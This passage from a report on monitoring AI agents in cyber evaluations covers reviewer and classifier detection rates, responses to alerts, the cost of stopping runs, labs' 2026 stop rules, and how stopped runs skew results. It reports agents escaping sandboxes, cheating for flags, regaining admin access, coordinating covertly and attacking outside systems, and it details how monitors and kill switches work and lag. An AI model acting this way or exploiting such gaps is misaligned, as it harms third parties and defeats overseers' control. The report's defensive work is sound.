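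**Second readers**, like second detectors, help most when their mistakes differ. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of bad runs would together catch 91%, if a flag from either one counts. Their false alarms would add up too. Breast screening deals with this by having the two readers or a third person settle disagreements. Taylor and Potts (2008) reviewed studies of this practice and found that it raised cancer detection by roughly 2% to 15% and slightly reduced the number of women called back for tests. The gain in detection is much smaller than independence would suggest.

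Adding more readers doesn't help when they all miss the same things. Xu and colleagues found that majority voting raised human accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9% across all their tasks but lowered it slightly, to 42.2%, on the sabotage transcripts. Majority voting is also the wrong rule for rare and serious problems, because two reviewers who missed the evidence can outvote the one who found it.

**AI triage**, in which a model checks everything first, has the most impressive results. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where testers refused 13.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring human approval for every command as well would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the commands were chosen because they were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the classifier on this test.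 In tests with more carefully hidden attacks, an improved version of the classifier missed 7%.

Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracks where an agent's files come from. It detected 89% of 120 forbidden actions, which is higher than any of their human reviewers' averages, though the software had rules written for these kinds of tasks. When it could block forbidden actions, the share that one agent completed fell from 43% to 5%.

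People are a less useful check on the AI's verdict than one might hope. When Xu and colleagues showed raters a model's two most likely answers to difficult questions, the raters' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose by about five points, which could have been due to chance. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at showing which of its answers were wrong, so sending people only the cases where the model is unsure would not reliably target its errors.

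Supervision can also narrow what people notice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people either used websites with manipulative designs themselves or watched recordings of an agent using them. Supervision improved the outcome for 10 of the 16 designs and worsened it for two. But people reported noticing fewer of the designs when supervising, because they looked mainly at what the agent had chosen. Someone who reviews only an AI monitor's flags may similarly stop thinking about what it didn't flag.

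To counter this, an evaluator can give reviewers some unflagged runs, mix in planted cases, and ask for their judgment before showing them the monitor's. No study has yet tested that combination on long runs. Anthropic still advises having a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment suggests keeping those reviews well apart from routine approvals, because reviewers are most likely to miss a dangerous request when it looks like the fifty before it.

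## What should happen when an alert fires?

A reviewer who thinks an alert is correct can note it and let the run continue, pause the run, cut its network access, end it, or stop the whole evaluation. The stronger responses prevent more harm, but they lose more results and can destroy evidence.

### What each response does to the evidence

| Response | What it keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
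| Note the alert and continue | the run, its result and a record of what the agent does next | records that the agent later deletes or falsifies |
| Pause the run | files, and memory if the whole sandbox freezes | open connections, which may time out |
| Cut the network | everything inside the sandbox | open connections, and the chance to see where the agent was going |
| End the run | records already stored elsewhere | memory, running programs, and files deleted with the sandbox |
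| Stop the evaluation | stored records of every run | the same as ending a run, for every run in progress |

Memory can hold things that no program has written to disk, such as a decrypted password. An evaluator who plans to end a run should therefore pause it first and copy both the memory and the disk.

A pause may not stop a job completely. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a monitor first sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next asks the model for output, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

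Refusing requests to the model prevents the agent from choosing new actions, but a program the agent has already started can keep running without the model. To stop the program too, the evaluator has to freeze the sandbox or cut its network access.

OpenAI's responses show why the order of steps matters. On July 5, responders preserved the compromised Artifactory service's storage before rebuilding the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the rebuild cleared the agents' message board as a side effect. Without the preserved storage, investigators might have lost the posts.

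On July 20, responders went further by shutting down six groups of containers that agents had created, blocking ExploitGym from running at all, and starting to replace the contents of compromised machines with clean copies. This last step removes anything an agent has hidden, but also any evidence that nobody has copied. OpenAI preserved the files that agents had stored in an outside account before removing them from it. Those files included the Hugging Face credentials that linked the two companies' incidents.

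Ending one run may not be enough if it has left something behind in a shared service. The agents that regained administrator access to Artifactory on July 19 used material left by earlier runs. In such cases, the evaluator has to clean the service or stop every run that can reach it.

### When is stopping worth the cost?

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that stopping would avert, and C the cost of stopping a harmless run. Stopping is worthwhile when:

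p × H > (1 − p) × C

Dividing both sides by p gives H > C × (1 − p) / p. The fraction (1 − p) / p is the number of false alerts for each real one, so the harm averted by one correct stop must exceed the total loss from the needless stops that come with it.

Suppose stopping a run needlessly costs $5,000 in wasted computing and staff time. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's runs, only 0.4% of alerts were real, or one for every 249 false ones. Stopping at every alert would be worthwhile only if each correct stop prevented more than about $1.2 million of harm.

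A second check changes this a great deal. The table uses the same example and invented cost. The automated check catches 95% of real problems and wrongly confirms 1% of false alerts. The human check uses results from Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, with the interface that gave the best catch rate. With that interface, the catch rate was 76%, and the volunteers refused 14% of harmless requests.

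| Response | Share of alerts that are real | Cost of each false alert | Harm averted must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first alert | 0.4% | $5,000 | $1.2 million |
| Stop if a person confirms it | 2% | $5,000 | $230,000 |
| Stop if an automated check confirms it | 28% | $5,000 | $13,000 |
| Pause for five minutes at the first alert | 0.4% | $50 | $12,000 |

The human check does worse mainly because it confirms too many false alerts. Trained staff with a written scope may do better than volunteers, but Anthropic's reviewers also dismissed some correct flags. The figures for the automated check again assume that the two detectors' errors are independent.

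The options in the last two rows work best together. The evaluator can pause the run briefly at the first alert, run an automated check, and stop the run only if the check confirms the problem. Across Anthropic's 141,006 runs, this would cost about $141,000 in needless pauses and stops, compared with about $7 million for stopping at every alert. Of the six bad runs that the first detector caught, the automated check would miss about 0.3 on average. Stopping at every alert would be better only if a missed run did more than about $24 million of harm.

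The evaluator can also vary the response by task. In the earlier example based on ExploitGym, about 81% of alerts were real on tasks that no model had solved, compared with 8% on other tasks. If a needless stop costs $5,000, stopping at every alert is worthwhile only if each justified stop averts more than about $1,200 of harm on an unsolved task, or $58,000 on any other.

H is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It includes only the damage that stopping can still prevent, so it shrinks as detection lag grows. An evaluator can roughly estimate it for each type of action before the evaluation begins. Publishing a package or using a credential outside the exercise could do serious harm within minutes, so it justifies an immediate block. A repeated tool call in a closed sandbox usually justifies only a note.

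C can also be much lower than it seems, because some runs have already stopped producing useful results. According to OpenAI, most agents involved in the July incident had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scorer also checked how they had found it, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the flag. The extra work did not improve their scores, so OpenAI would have lost no valid measurements by ending those runs.

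When responders already know that an alert is real, as they did on June 27, p is close to 1 and even modest harm justifies a pause.

### The rules adopted in 2026

NIST's current guidance on handling security incidents, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), is to define in advance what counts as an incident, preserve the integrity of the evidence, and apply set criteria for starting recovery. It covers cybersecurity in general, so an evaluator still has to decide which agent behaviour counts as an incident.

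OpenAI is drawing up such a list. Its triggers for escalation include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. Under the coordination trigger, the message board would have been a reason to escalate in May, whether or not anyone recognised a software flaw. The plan also specifies who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

Under the rules OpenAI published in August, its monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, a person still had to do this, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the process as "immediately halted"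 at that point. OpenAI was still developing a way to terminate evaluations when nobody answered the page.

The rule rightly leads to a pause when doubt remains, but it lets the activity continue while people investigate. If a half-hour pause costs $300 and 28% of severe alerts are real, pausing first is cheaper whenever a real problem would do more than about $800 of harm in that half hour. The malicious package in Anthropic's incident reached 15 real systems in roughly an hour, about as long as OpenAI's two 30-minute periods combined.

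In practice, a response can take longer still. A month after OpenAI published these rules, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that an agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox and run for two and a half hours. Some of that time may have passed before any alert fired, so responders didn't necessarily break the 30-minute rule.

OpenAI has since automated more of the process. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the run, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. This is a longer version of the second check. According to 凤凰网, Control Room also lets a monitor pause a job directly if the risk is high enough. If Control Room fails, or someone shuts it down or tampers with it,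 the system refuses all requests to the model until Control Room recovers. Control Room covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to others.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work, eWeek reports. An evaluator needs this extra computing on every run, whether or not an alert fires, so it affects the decision to monitor but not the decision to stop a particular run.

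Anthropic acts before it investigates. Its escape classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, and Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to have their monitors alert a person and end any run that breaks its stated scope. This avoids the half-hour gap in OpenAI's August rule, but a false alarm ends the whole run. Pausing the run instead would lose less work and keep most of the protection, as long as the pause also stops background programs.

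AISI relied on people in July, when it ended every run within an hour of the alert. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models. In August, AISI said it was introducing live monitoring that could flag or block out-of-scope actions, and this was in place by October 1. All three organisations therefore had live systems operating by November, although their reports include little information about how often those systems stop harmless runs.

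The two companies also paused work far beyond the affected runs. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting manual review at the end of August. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the breach on July 25. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber abilities. The $5,000 in the example is far too low for pauses on this scale, but a flaw shared by every run can also do far more harm than one bad run.

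### How stopping runs distorts the results

A run stopped by an alert has no final result, and the stopped runs are not a random sample. In AISI's evaluation, nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions came from one model. At OpenAI, the agents' message board was mostly about tasks that no model had solved. A monitor that stopped such runs would mostly remove runs on the hardest tasks or by the most persistent agents.

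Suppose an evaluation has 60 runs on easier tasks and 40 on hard ones. Without any stops, the agent would solve 45 of the easier tasks and four of the hard ones, for a success rate of 49%. A monitor stops 20 of the hard runs, two of which would have succeeded. The reported rate now depends on what the evaluator does with those 20 runs:

| Treatment of the stopped runs | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
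| Leave them out | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| Count them as failures | 47 of 100 (47%) |
| Repeat the same tasks, with two successes | 49 of 100 (49%) |

Leaving out the stopped runs makes the agent look ten percentage points better than it is, because most of the remaining tasks are easy. Repeating the tasks from those runs restores the mix of easy and hard tasks. This works less well if the stopped runs differed from other attempts at the same tasks, for example because the agent had tried harder.

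Leaving out stopped runs can also understate the success rate. If the monitor had instead stopped 20 runs in which the agent was persistent enough that 15 would have succeeded, leaving them out would give 34 of 80, or about 43%. An evaluator usually can't tell whether the rate is too high or too low, because nobody knows how the stopped runs would have ended.

Stopping runs can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a monitor had stopped exactly the runs in which AISI found unsanctioned actions, which were nine of 43 for Mythos 5 and one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose also that each model would have solved 60% of its runs, including 60% of the stopped ones. If the evaluator counted stopped runs as failures, Mythos 5 would score 47% and GPT-5.6 Sol 58%, even though they were equally good at the task.

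Whether a stopped run should count as a failure depends on what the evaluation measures. If it measures whether an agent can do the task within its scope, a confirmed violation is a failure, not missing data. But many cyber evaluations measure how dangerous a model could be. An agent that escapes its sandbox has shown more ability than the task required, so counting the escape as a failure would make the more dangerous model look weaker.

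Stopping every run at once, by contrast, cuts off mostly long runs. If equal numbers of five-hour and 45-hour runs start at a steady rate, about 90% of the runs in progress at any moment are 45-hour runs. A failure of Control Room would also cut off mostly long runs, even though it has nothing to do with how the agents behave.

Blocking one action and letting the agent continue avoids gaps in the data but changes the test, since the agent learns where a boundary is. Instructions can change behaviour even more. OpenAI found that using its ChatGPT harness and system prompt could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Such an evaluation would produce far fewer alerts, but its score might be a weaker measure of what the model can do without those instructions.

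Evaluators can limit these problems by setting the rules before the first run. The rules should state which alerts stop a run, who can override them, how stopped runs count, and how many times staff may repeat a task. Otherwise staff may let a flagged run finish because it seems close to a solution, but stop a similar run that is going badly. If an alert turns out to be false, the evaluator can resume the paused run and extend its time limit by the length of the pause.

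The results should list stopped runs separately for each model and task, with the reason for each stop and whether anyone confirmed the problem. The evaluator can then give a range by counting all the stopped runs first as failures and then as successes. In the 100-run example, the range is 47% to 67%. The width of the range equals the share of runs stopped. If a detector stops about 1% of runs, as in the example based on Anthropic's review, the range is only about one percentage point wide, and that little uncertainty is a weak reason to let a suspicious run continue. For Mythos 5 at AISI, the range would have been 21 points wide.
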